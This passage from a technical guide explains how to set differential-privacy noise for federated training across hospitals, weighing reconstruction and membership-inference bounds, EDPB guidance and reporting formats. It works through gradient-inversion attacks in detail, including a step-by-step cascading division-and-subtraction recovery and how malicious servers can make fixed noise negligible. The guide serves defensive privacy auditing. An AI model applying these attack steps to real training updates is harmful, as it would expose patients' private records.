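Balle and colleagues' original limit used Rényi differential privacy, another way of measuring privacy loss. For κ = one in a million, it gives nearly the same answer at σ = 5, but at σ = 1 it gives 11% instead of 5.6%. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi also worked from Rényi differential privacy in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022). They used Fano's inequality, a standard result on how reliably anyone can guess a value from limited information, to choose ε for data with a finite set of possible values.

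A proved limit could be far too cautious if no real attack came near it. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tested this with an attack in which the attacker knows all the other records and has ten candidates for the missing one. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known gradients from the noisy sum and takes the inner product of the remainder with each candidate's clipped gradient. The attacker then guesses the candidate with the highest total over all steps.

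They ran the attack while fine-tuning the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 10 and 100. Its success rate was close to the computed limit each time, whereas Balle and colleagues' older limit did not rule out any success rate at ε = 10 or 100. A gradient-matching attack that ignored the list of candidates did much worse. The gap between the attack's success rate and the limit widened with more candidates, but remained fairly small for ε below 10 and up to 1,024 candidates. In these conditions, a team that lowered the noise below the computed level would expose people to an existing attack.

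The same experiments showed that ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues trained models on MNIST for 100 steps, with σ chosen to give ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. When each record had a 1% chance of entering a step, the limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right record from ten candidates was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each record had a 99% chance, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. Kaissis and colleagues explain that settings with the same (ε, δ) pair can have different curves, and the risk depends on the height of the curve at κ.

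Neither paper has a closed formula for training with random sampling. Hayes and colleagues estimate the limit by simulation. Kaissis and colleagues use a faster approximation, but caution that an approximation isn't necessarily a valid upper limit until someone has checked it. If the server knows who took part, the exact Gaussian formula applies.

### Choosing κ honestly

Reconstruction limits allow less noise than membership limits only when blind guesses rarely succeed. Suppose the hospitals want to limit the chance of a successful reconstruction to 0.1% over 100 rounds. If κ, the chance that a blind guess succeeds, is one in a million, σ = 6.0 is enough, well below the 14.7 or 29.3 needed against membership attacks. But in the hospitals' own test, reviewers match the reconstruction to one of 20 X-rays, so κ can be 5%. Limiting the attack's success rate in that test to 10% requires σ =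 27.5.

κ can easily be set much too small. The chance of guessing every pixel of a photograph is practically zero, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the attacker may want only the four digits of a car's number plate. There are 10,000 possibilities, so κ is at least one in 10,000. At σ = 1 and ten rounds, the limit is then 29%, compared with 5.6% for κ = one in a million. If the attacker already knows two of the digits, κ rises to one in 100.

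A rare condition causes the opposite problem. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. With κ that high, the limit on overall success is close to 100%, so the hospitals can't use it to judge how well the ill patients are protected. They should instead limit the share of ill patients an attacker can identify at a low false-positive rate, using the noise table's column for comparing two datasets.

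*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that the inequality success ≤ 1 − f(κ) holds for all three risks in its title. Re-identification here means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data, and attribute inference means guessing a missing detail such as HIV status. A team can therefore compute the curve f once and read the limit for each risk at its own κ. For the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, a standard conversion from ε limited an attacker's gain over a blind guess to a figure above 99 percentage points. The limit was 73 points using Rényi differential privacy and 52 using the curve.

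Teams can choose κ to make a release look safe. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge this and ask teams to justify their choice with realistic threats. They also offer a limit that holds for every κ at once. In a test with GPT-2, they capped an attacker's gain over any blind guess at 15 points. The new calculation needed about 20% less noise than the one based on Rényi differential privacy, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

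The largest gain over all values of κ equals the largest TPR minus FPR, so the objection to advantage also applies to a ceiling on this gain. A ceiling of 15 points would by itself let an attacker raise a one-in-a-million chance to 15%. A single release with Gaussian noise at that ceiling raises it only to about six in a million, but showing this requires the full curve. A team that uses the ceiling for convenience should still compute the limit at the values of κ it cares about.

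### Many targets and partial reconstructions

The limits so far concern one person at a time. A hospital may also want to know how many of its patients an attacker could expose together. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, answer this for attacks on many people, each with a different chance p of a correct blind guess. If δ = 0, the attacker succeeds against each person with a probability of at most

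e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p),

and the total number of successes is no more likely to be large than if each were an independent coin flip with that probability.

For 1,000 patients with p = 0.1% and ε = 1, the probability is 0.27%. The attacker would expose one patient on average by guessing blindly. With the model's output, the attacker would expose at most 2.7 on average, and would expose seven or more at most about 2% of the time. If the team uses Gaussian noise, it has to add the number of patients times δ to that 2%, which adds one percentage point for δ = 10⁻⁵.

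When neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, Swanberg and colleagues also report substantially lower limits for a single target than the 2025 inequality gives. Their proof requires the records to be independent, which would not be true if the data included close relatives with the same inherited condition, or two scans of one patient counted as two records.

A partial reconstruction can also do harm, even if it misses the cut-off for success. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, therefore limit how accurate a reconstruction can be instead of how likely it is to succeed. They first compute the most information that training can reveal about a record, which is k/(2σ² ln 2) bits when the server knows that a client took part in k rounds. Ten rounds reveal at most 0.29 bits at σ = 5 and 7.2 bits at σ = 1, while picking out one of a million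 equally likely records takes about 20 bits. They then estimate from sample images how much records vary, and combine this estimate with the limit on information to get a lower limit on the average error of any reconstruction.

The limit is a share of the error an attacker would make by always submitting the average image. For a classifier trained on photographs of celebrities at ε = 16, no attack could bring the error below 51% of that baseline. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point less than without privacy. Before training, a team can run the calculation in reverse to choose σ for a required attacker error.

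However, the limit is an average over the whole population, and Bourne and Allison state that it doesn't rule out much better reconstructions of particular people. Aerni and colleagues' objection to average attack scores also applies here. The limit is useful for estimating how much an attacker typically recovers, but the hospitals shouldn't set σ by it alone if they want to protect their most unusual patients.

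### What has to be true for the limit to hold

A computed limit covers every attack on the system in the calculation, but the system the team runs may differ, often in how it clips updates. Suppose a team chooses σ = 4.6 for ten rounds, but its code clips each of a network's three layers to C separately. The whole update can then be as long as √3·C, and the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% is about 13% instead of 5%. Similar errors arise if clients set the noise from their own gradients, reuse random numbers, or send the server other figures without noise, such as their average training loss.

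Logging the length of each clipped update and the spread of the noise will catch some of these errors, and an audit can catch others. If the limit is 5% and an attacker identifies 100 of 1,000 independent canaries at an FPR of 1%, either the code or the calculation is wrong.

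## Whether very light noise is defensible when the computed limit says little

If a team can tolerate only very light noise, a correctly computed limit on an attacker's success rules out almost nothing. At σ = 0.02, the limit for a single release allows a membership attacker to identify practically every member at a false-positive rate of 1%. Yet reconstruction attacks often fail at that noise level, and the model loses almost no accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether those failures justify using so little noise.

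### The case for light noise

The computed limit assumes an attacker who already holds the target's record. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, object that someone who has a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model. They think patients worry more about a stranger recovering the scan, and they compared three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker has the target scan and only needs to match it to the gradient.
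- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the scan. An imaginary algorithm supplies a reconstruction that is either perfect or wrong, and the attacker has to decide which.
- The realistic attacker is a malicious server. It puts two fully connected layers at the front of the model, makes clients send the gradient of one image at a time, and runs the division attack.

They computed limits for the first two attackers. For the malicious server, they ran the attack and counted a reconstruction as successful if its SSIM was above 0.8.

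They used RadImageNet (1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images), HAM10000 (10,015 photographs of skin lesions) and MSD Liver (131 CT scans). For the first two datasets, the model scores below are correlations between the predicted and true diagnoses, and guessing scores 0%. For the liver scans, the scores measure how well the model outlined tumours.

| Data | ε | Model score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Malicious server |
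|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | no noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 42.8% | 22% | 0.8% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | no noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 20 | 5.6% | 74% | 27% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 10⁹ | 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
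| MSD Liver | no noise | 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The liver scan results are the best evidence for light noise. A model trained at ε = 20 can hardly find tumours, while one trained at ε = 10⁹ performs as well as one trained without noise, and the attack still fails. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

RadImageNet gives much less reason to use light noise. At ε = 8, the model loses only three points and the worst-case limit stays at 0.04%, although that limit covers single images and some patients contributed several. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of published results, also reports losses that vary widely. In one study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3. In a study of chest CT scans, it fell only from 99.5% to 97.4% at ε = 8. A team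 therefore has to measure the loss on its own task before it can say that heavier noise would ruin the model.

### Why the malicious server failed

Ziller and colleagues calibrated their lightest noise settings empirically against a single attack, trying values of ε a thousand times apart to find one at which the reconstructions still resembled noise. At ε = 10¹⁵, the same server recovered 39% of the liver images almost perfectly.

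For HAM10000, ε = 10⁹ corresponded to σ = 0.02 in the attack. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If a gradient of length C is spread evenly over them, each value is about C/388, and noise of 0.02C is nearly eight times as large. The division attack therefore returns an image that looks like static.

An attacker who knows what skin photographs look like could discard much of that noise. If such photographs varied in only 1,000 known directions, the remaining noise would have a length of

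0.02C · √1,000 ≈ 0.63C,

which is less than the signal. The server could also combine rounds. The models trained for 100 passes over the data, so a server that matched up the messages from one photograph could average away nine-tenths of the noise.

Ziller and colleagues' server did neither. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), the server might know the size of the images but nothing about their contents. Three of the same researchers later worked on *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), which describes a diffusion-model attack against DP-SGD. It reports that knowledge of real images strongly affects reconstruction, and that existing limits model this risk poorly.

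The limit on reconstruction shows roughly what light noise can protect. At σ = 0.02, it guarantees a success rate below 1% for one release only if a blind guess succeeds less than about once in 10⁵⁹⁷ attempts, which is equivalent to guessing about 2,000 random bits. An exact copy of a photograph may well contain more information than that, so light noise can prevent exact copying. But identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, and a diagnosis takes fewer, so the limit doesn't rule out learning either. Over 100 rounds, the threshold rises to about 180,000 bits, which is more than many compressed photographs contain.

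Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to the computed limit. They recommend a very large ε only when the alternative is no privacy at all. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* says that without differential privacy, only the attack's imperfections protect the data, and defenders usually can't control those in advance. With light noise, membership and short facts about a patient depend almost as much on those imperfections for protection.

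### When a server that only watches can reconstruct images

Most servers probably don't tamper with the model. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that such a server can rarely reconstruct training images from the gradients of modern image models. They gave the attacker the correct labels and, in most tests, the gradient of a single image, with no noise. Of five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and even that reconstruction failed when the batch contained two images.

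They also tested whether matching the client's gradient more closely would lead the search towards the true image. They started from random noise, moved in small steps towards the true image, and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For three object detectors in normal training, the best random step usually matched the client's gradient better than the step towards the true image, so a longer search would be unlikely to help.

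These results depend on small details. In an 18-layer network, moving the normalisation step from after to before each convolution made the attack succeed. One detector, in an unusual training mode, resisted an attack computed in single precision but leaked when the attacker used double precision. Valadi and colleagues also tested only one target per setting and excluded attacks that use learned knowledge of images. They say their conclusions don't cover common medical set-ups, which often use small networks and low-resolution images. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, which simulated 36 institutions, recovered individual chest X-rays from the updates of two large networks, especially late in training.

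Excessive caution has drawbacks too. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patients, and the project was not extended. But that project used tables of patient data, and the study of image models provides little evidence about tabular data.

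### Recovering a batch one record at a time

In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi showed in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that an observing server can recover large batches exactly if the model's first layer is fully connected. Their attack extends the division attack.

Suppose a batch contains the records (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). One unit responds only to the first record, and its gradient is (2, 1, 2). Dividing the first two numbers by the last gives (1, 0.5), the first record. Another unit responds to both records, and its gradient is (1.6, 2.9, 4), so the same division gives a mixture of the two. But the server has the model, so it can run the first record through it and compute that record's contribution to the second gradient, which is (1, 0.5, 1). Subtracting this leaves (0.6, 2.4, 3), and division then gives the second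 record, (0.2, 0.8).

In a real network, each recovered record can expose others in this way. Before subtracting a record, the server tries every possible label and checks whether the record would produce the gradient it observed. A mixture of records fails this check, so the server knows which reconstructions are real.

The results seem to contradict Valadi and colleagues, but the two papers studied different models.

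| | Valadi and colleagues | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Search for an image with a matching gradient | Division and subtraction |
| First layer | Convolutions or image patches | Fully connected |
| Model | Mostly modern image models | Two layers, random starting weights |
| Batch size | Mostly 1 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Local training | One step | One step |
| Recovery from ImageNet | Partial for one of five models | 99.7% of 64 images, 94.7% of 128, 17.5% of 256 |
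| Noise | None | None |

The cascading attack undermines a general claim that servers that only watch can't reconstruct data, though it doesn't show that modern image models leak. Valadi and colleagues left out attacks of this type partly because they typically require tampering, but this one doesn't. It also works on tabular data, which teams often analyse with fully connected networks. On a dataset of smartphone movement measurements, it recovered every record in batches of 64 and about half in batches of 128.

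Large batches don't protect everyone either. In a batch of 1,024 ImageNet images, the attack still recovered 0.7%, or about seven images. It recovers unusual records first, so the people it exposes may be the easiest to recognise.

Nobody has reported how the cascading attack performs against noise. If noise changed the first unit's gradient from (2, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 2.2), the server would recover (0.91, 0.45) and then subtract the wrong amount from the second unit. The published check would probably reject the record. The attack might therefore fail at very low noise, as DAGER did on text, but that would not show that a version built for noisy gradients would also fail.

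In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a malicious server to recover all 2,048 records in a client's income data over 11 rounds and could certify each one, but they left testing against privacy defences to future work. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested noise against *LOKI*, another malicious-server attack, and some images leaked until the noise reached a standard deviation of 5, which they say would destroy the model's accuracy. They don't mention clipping in that test, and their attack enlarges the gradients. Without clipping, a malicious server can make the gradients so large that any fixed noise becomes negligible. Ziller and colleagues' clients did clip, which may explain why much lighter noise stopped the attack in their test.

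### Why a team can't correct the choice later

A server that saves an update and the model it sent out can run an attack on them at any time. If someone publishes a better attack in ten years, the team can add more noise to future updates but not to the saved ones. Withdrawing the finished model doesn't protect the saved updates either. A child's scan or a genetic record may remain sensitive for decades.

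This argument applies mainly to attacks by servers that only observe training. In Diana and colleagues' attack, the server has to choose the model's weights during training, so nobody can run it on updates from a round in which the server behaved honestly. The cascading attack, however, needs only the saved model and gradient.

Such attacks are improving quickly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that a watching server could exactly recover batches of about 25 images in 2024 and about 65 in 2025, before their own attack reached 128. Valadi and colleagues, by contrast, point out that search-based attacks have used essentially the same objective for seven years. They argue, correctly, that no algorithm can recover information a gradient doesn't contain, but a gradient with very light noise still contains a lot.

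Even a small yearly chance that someone finds an attack that defeats the chosen noise adds up. If the chance is 5% a year, for example, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% over 20 years, though nobody has a good way to estimate the yearly figure. A computed limit avoids this risk because it covers every later attack on the same updates. Secure aggregation also helps, because a server that never receives separate updates can't save them for a later attack.

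### Guarantees against weaker attackers

Some researchers compromise by proving limits for an attacker who knows less than differential privacy assumes. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) assume an attacker who knows the model, the candidate record and the general distribution of the data, but not the other records in the training set. The natural variation among those other records then hides the candidate record, much as added noise would.

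Suppose a server receives the sum of 101 patients' gradients. Along the direction of the target's gradient, each of the other 100 gradients has a standard deviation of 0.5C, so their sum has a standard deviation of 5C. A target gradient of length C shifts the sum by only 0.2 standard deviations. If the attacker measures only in this direction and the sum is roughly normal, the TPR at an FPR of 1% is 1.7% without added noise. If the attacker knows the other 100 records, the limit on the TPR is 100% without noise, and σ = 1 lowers it only to 9.2%.

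This protection disappears if the attacker knows the other records, or if the target's gradient points in a direction in which the others hardly vary. A patient with a rare disease may have such a gradient. Leemann and colleagues say their guarantee also protects the most vulnerable people because it covers low false-positive rates. But their definition averages over people drawn from the population, so, like an average attack score, it can hide a few people who are always identifiable.

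*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) starts from the noise that a given ε requires and computes a separate privacy parameter for a particular dataset, so a team would have to repeat the calculation for new data.

| Threat model | What the attacker has | Who could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Every other record and the candidate | Nobody |
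| Leemann and colleagues | The model, the candidate and the general distribution | A participant who knows or plants other records |
| Ziller and colleagues, relaxed | The model, some of the data, and reconstructions that are perfect or wrong | Someone who already has the target's scan |
| Ziller and colleagues, realistic | Control of the model and knowledge of image size | Anyone with similar public images |

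Relaxed limits support moderate noise better than very light noise. For HAM10000 at ε = 20, Ziller and colleagues' limit falls from 22% to 0.8% if the attacker doesn't have the scan. At ε = 10⁹, the limit is 100% whether or not the attacker has the scan.

### When each choice is reasonable

Very light noise is reasonable when the only alternative is no noise, because it has little downside and stops some attacks. The team should first have shown that it can't train a useful model with a meaningful limit, even with a pretrained network and per-patient clipping. Its main concern should be attackers recovering exact copies of large records, and it should accept that attackers may learn who took part. Clients must clip their updates, and secure aggregation should keep the server from collecting each client's update separately.

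Light noise is a poor choice if membership in the training data is sensitive, if leaking even a short fact could do harm, or if the data will stay sensitive long after training. It is also hard to defend for small batches of tabular data in a fully connected network, because a server that observes the gradients already has an exact attack when no noise is added.

A relaxed guarantee suits a team that controls who can see or add records and wants to protect typical people. It doesn't suit a federation where the server might collude with a client, because the client knows its own records.

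The four hospitals don't yet have a reason to choose light noise. The computed noise may well leave them a useful model if they train only the last layer of a pretrained network, and they should try that before deciding that a meaningful limit reduces accuracy too much.

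## Choosing the final setting, its margin and what to report

The four hospitals have a computed noise level, σ = 14.7, and a set of attacks to run. They still have to decide what to do if the attack results and the calculation imply different noise levels, how much noise to add beyond the minimum, and what to publish.

### Combining the calculation with the attacks

The team calculates the minimum noise and uses the attacks to look for mistakes in the calculation or the code, and for harms it overlooked when it chose its limit.

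1. Choose a limit on the risk, such as a TPR of at most 5% at an FPR of 1%.
2. Compute the least σ that meets the limit for the largest number of rounds any client may join.
3. Choose C and the learning rate on public data, train the model and check that it is accurate enough to use.
4. Attack the system exactly as it will run, using canaries and the strongest attacks available.
5. If an attack beats the computed limit, find the fault and return to step 2.
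6. If an attack stays within the limit but does harm the team hadn't foreseen, set a stricter limit and return to step 2.
7. If every attack fails, keep the computed σ.

A successful attack can therefore raise the noise, but no number of failed attacks can lower it below the computed value.

Adding noise is the wrong response in step 5. Suppose a bug makes one hospital clip each X-ray separately instead of each patient's whole contribution. A patient with four X-rays can then shift the sum by up to 4C. The hospital could raise σ until its canaries with two X-rays each were safe again, but patients with more X-rays would still be exposed.

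Such bugs occur even in published software. Damien Desfontaines's privacy blog, *Ted is writing things*, describes a new auditing method that found many of them in differential-privacy libraries. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) compares writing such code to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommends using existing libraries where possible.

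The team also has to allow for chance before declaring a fault. With a limit of 5% and 500 independent canaries, an attack at a true FPR of 1% should identify at most 25 canaries on average, and 34 or more only about 5% of the time.

Step 6 matters because a limit on one risk can leave another high. At σ = 14.7 over 100 rounds, an attacker who can guess a yes-or-no diagnosis correctly half the time may be right up to 75% of the time after seeing the updates. If an attack on diagnoses came close to 75%, the hospitals might decide to cap its success at 60%, which would require a σ of about 40.

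### When no useful model meets the limit

A team can change the training to reduce the noise before weakening the limit. The required σ grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the hospitals' training from 100 rounds to 25 halves σ to about 7.3. Doubling the number of patients at each hospital halves the noise on the average gradient. Training a quarter as many weights halves the length of the noise vector.

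The hospitals can also add less noise if they change whom they trust. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the four noisy messages, so each hospital can add half as much noise. But a hospital that colludes with the server can subtract its own noise, so the noise from the other three has to be enough without it. Each hospital then has to add 1/√3, or about 58%, of the original amount.

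A contract that forbids the server's operator from attacking the updates is not a substitute for technical protection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that contracts should only supplement technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract.

If none of this produces a useful model, the team can drop the project or rely on the fact that its attacks failed. If it relies on the failed attacks, it should describe the protection as empirical rather than present a huge ε as a guarantee. It should also publish the computed limit, even if that limit is close to 100%.

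### Choosing the MNIST setting again

Wei and colleagues chose σ = 5 with C = 2 for handwritten digits. The table compares that choice with two others from their grid. The last two columns assume that whoever runs the server knows the client took part in ten rounds and is trying to distinguish the client's updates from pure noise.

| Setting | Model accuracy | Measured attack success | 95% upper limit on that success, for 100 attempts | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
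|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 5, C = 2 | 93.6% | 0% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.6 |
| σ = 6, C = 2 | 92.2% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| σ = 6, C = 1 | 94.4% | 10% | 16% | 3.6% | 2.1 |

All three settings meet a 5% limit on the TPR. Raising σ from 5 to 6 at C = 2 lowers accuracy by 1.4 points and the setting's TPR limit from 4.5% to 3.6%, but makes no visible difference to the attack. Reducing C to 1 more than recovers the lost accuracy and leaves the setting's TPR limit unchanged, but the attack then succeeds 10% of the time.

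A team following the procedure would treat that 10% success rate as a sign of a possible fault. At σ = 6, an attack on one clipped update can succeed 10% of the time only if a blind guess succeeds at least 7.4% of the time. So either the success criterion is loose enough for blind guesses to meet it that often, or the system didn't clip the updates and add noise to them as described.

If guessing explains the 10%, σ = 6 with C = 1 is the best of the three settings. Its limit is lower than that of the published choice, and it is 0.8 points more accurate. If the clipping or the noise was wrong, the computed limits don't hold for any of the three settings, including the two at which the attack failed. Before training on private data, the team should find out which explanation is right by attacking pure noise and logging the lengths of the clipped updates.

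A server that compares two possible datasets is harder to stop. Its highest TPR is 14% at σ = 5 and 10% at σ = 6, and limiting it to 5% requires σ = 9.3. Wei and colleagues didn't test σ above 6, but a higher σ need not ruin the model if C is small. With C = 0.5, σ = 9.3 adds noise of about 4.7 to each coordinate, less than half the 10 added at their chosen setting. At the nearest setting they tested, σ = 6 with C = 0.5, the model was 94.9% accurate.

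### Where to put the margin

The sweep can't show how much protection a practitioner gains by choosing σ = 6 instead of σ = 5 as a 20% safety margin. The attack failed at both noise levels when the clipping norm C was 2, but succeeded at σ = 6 when C was 1. Its success depends mostly on the noise per coordinate, σC, while the privacy guarantee depends on σ.

The sweep also can't show how much noise a better attack would withstand. Kalikman and colleagues' text attack recovered most of a sentence at 100 times the noise that had stopped an older attack from recovering anything, so a 20% margin would not have prevented it.

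The team can use the calculation to state what a margin covers. With a 5% limit on the TPR, σ = 5 covers clients that take part in up to 11 rounds, and σ = 6 covers those that take part in up to 16. ModelCloak's server picks clients at random, so of 1,000 clients, about 300 would take part in more than 11 of the 100 rounds and about 20 in more than 16. Raising σ from 5 to 6 therefore keeps about 280 more clients within the limit.

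Teams should also plan for future training. If the hospitals expect to train a second model on the same patients for another 100 rounds, they need σ = 20.8 in both runs to keep the combined TPR at 5%. If they use σ = 14.7 in the first run and decide on a second one later, no amount of noise in the second run can keep the combined TPR at 5%, because the first run alone already allows a TPR of 5%.

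The EDPB recommends safety margins when an assessment depends on what particular attackers can do, since they may later obtain leaked data or better tools. A claim based on failed attacks needs such a margin because, unlike a computed limit, it doesn't cover these changes. There is no reliable way to calculate how much extra noise the margin requires.

### When to calculate or test again

| Change | What the team should do |
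|---|---|
| Someone publishes a stronger attack | Adapt it to the system's noise and run it. The computed limit still holds. |
| More rounds, or another model trained on the same data | Recompute σ before the extra training starts. |
| A new model or a different set of trained layers | Check that the code still clips the whole contribution to C, then repeat the attacks. |
| New hospitals or different patients | Plant new canaries that are as exposed as the most unusual new patients. |
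| Fewer clients in a round, or smaller batches | Recompute the noise on the sum if clients share it, then attack the smallest groups and batches. |

When each client adds a share of the noise, a smaller group adds less in total. This is easy to overlook because the settings in the code stay the same. Suppose 100 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of C/10, so that the sum has σ = 1. If 36 clients lose their connection and 64 updates arrive, the noise on the sum falls to √64/10 = 0.8 times C. The highest TPR an attack can reach at an FPR of 1% rises from 9.2% to 14% for that round. Either the server should discard such a round, or the clients should add enough noise for the smallest group the server will accept.

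A new attack is most serious for a team whose protection is only empirical. That team can still delete stored copies of old updates, stop training and tell the people affected.

The European Data Protection Board calls it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically, because the likelihood of identifying people usually grows over time. If that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data count as personal again, and whoever controls them is accountable under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

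### What European regulators accept as evidence

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) told national regulators that they should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests when judging a claim that an AI model is anonymous. But passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Regulators may expect tougher tests for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use.

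The EDPB also wants regulators to check the threat model behind the protective measures, and who tested the AI model, when, how and to what extent. A developer who can't show that the measures were effective may breach the GDPR's accountability rules. CNIL, the French regulator, says in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* that the documentation should in most cases include the results of re-identification attacks. Its *PANAME* project is developing a shared software library for such tests.

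Under the 2026 draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average success rate is not enough. An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person. The EDPB makes an exception when the attacker can't tell which result is right. In its example, someone infers the salaries of all of a company's employees but gets only one right. Both points support measuring TPR at a low FPR on the most exposed people, since that shows whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence.

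The EDPB also warns against assuming that attackers lack motivation, because motives change and are hard to establish. That weakens Ziller and colleagues' argument that someone who already has a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model.

### What to publish

NIST published the final version of Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations judge privacy claims. NIST's example is a software vendor who claims that its product makes re-identification impossible. In the earlier draft, Near and Darais explained that two guarantees with the same ε aren't directly comparable if their values of δ differ, or if one protects a single record and the other a whole person.

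Kulynych's 2026 blog post *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives an example in which comparing ε alone is misleading. Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. At an FPR of 1%, the highest TPR an attack can reach is 15.5% in the first case and 14.4% in the second.

Kulynych recommends instead publishing μ, the signal-to-noise ratio from the earlier calculations. For a server that knows a client took part in k rounds, μ is √k/σ, and μ alone determines the whole trade-off curve exactly.

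If the analysis counts random sampling as protection, μ describes the curve only approximately. Kulynych suggests checking the fit with a measure called regret, and considers a regret below 1% small enough to ignore in most cases. For one DP-SGD training run, regret was 0.1% for μ = 1.57 and 21% for the pair ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵. A team should publish the exact curve for methods that a Gaussian curve doesn't fit well, such as randomised response, in which people sometimes give a random answer.

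The hospitals' report could look like this, with invented test results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | One patient with all their X-rays, added or removed |
| Attacker's view | Every hospital's noisy update in every round, and who took part |
| Clipping | Each patient's whole gradient, to C = 1 |
| Noise | Gaussian, σ = 14.7, added by each hospital to its own sum |
| Participation | Every hospital, for at most 100 rounds |
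| Computed limit | μ = 0.68; TPR at most 5% at 1% FPR; ε = 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Tuning | C and learning rate chosen on public X-rays; no other training runs on patients' data |
| Attacks | Each method and version, what the attacker knew, who ran it and when |
| Reconstruction result | 0 successes in 299 independent attempts; 95% upper limit 1.0% |
| Membership result | TPR on canaries at 1% FPR, with the number of canaries, the number of training runs and a confidence interval |
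| Next review | A date, and the changes that would bring it forward |

The hospitals should list the attacks that succeeded as well as those that failed, and any settings they rejected after training on patients' data. Publishing σ and C doesn't weaken the protection, since the limit already assumes that the attacker knows them.

### Google's keyboard models

Google has published privacy parameters for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which uses federated learning. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google deployed a Spanish next-word prediction model in February 2022, the first Gboard model in production with a formal differential-privacy guarantee. Google trained it with DP-FTRL, a method that limits how often each device takes part instead of relying on random sampling.

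The published guarantee is ρ = 0.81, where ρ measures privacy loss under a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, which DP-FTRL uses, ρ = μ²/2, so μ is about 1.27. The highest TPR an attack can reach at an FPR of 1% is therefore about 15%. The same guarantee could also be stated as ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ or as ε = 8.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The protection of Gboard's models varies considerably by language. Desfontaines's list of deployed systems on *Ted is writing things* gives them values of ε from 0.69 to 10.61 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the noise is Gaussian, the highest true-positive rate an attack can reach at a false-positive rate of 1% is about 1.6% at the low end of that range and 41% at the high end. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* explains that ρ depends on the noise, the number of rounds and how often devices take part, and that small populations make it hard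 to keep both privacy and accuracy.

By 2023, Google had launched more than twenty such models and required differential privacy for every new one. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) identifies the clipping norm, the number of updates per round, device participation and pre-training as important influences on privacy and accuracy. The team used adaptive clipping to reduce tuning.

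The server adds the noise, so the published guarantees limit what people can learn from the models but not what Google's server can learn from the updates. Google also used secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, to train the next-word models for US English and for Spanish in Spain.
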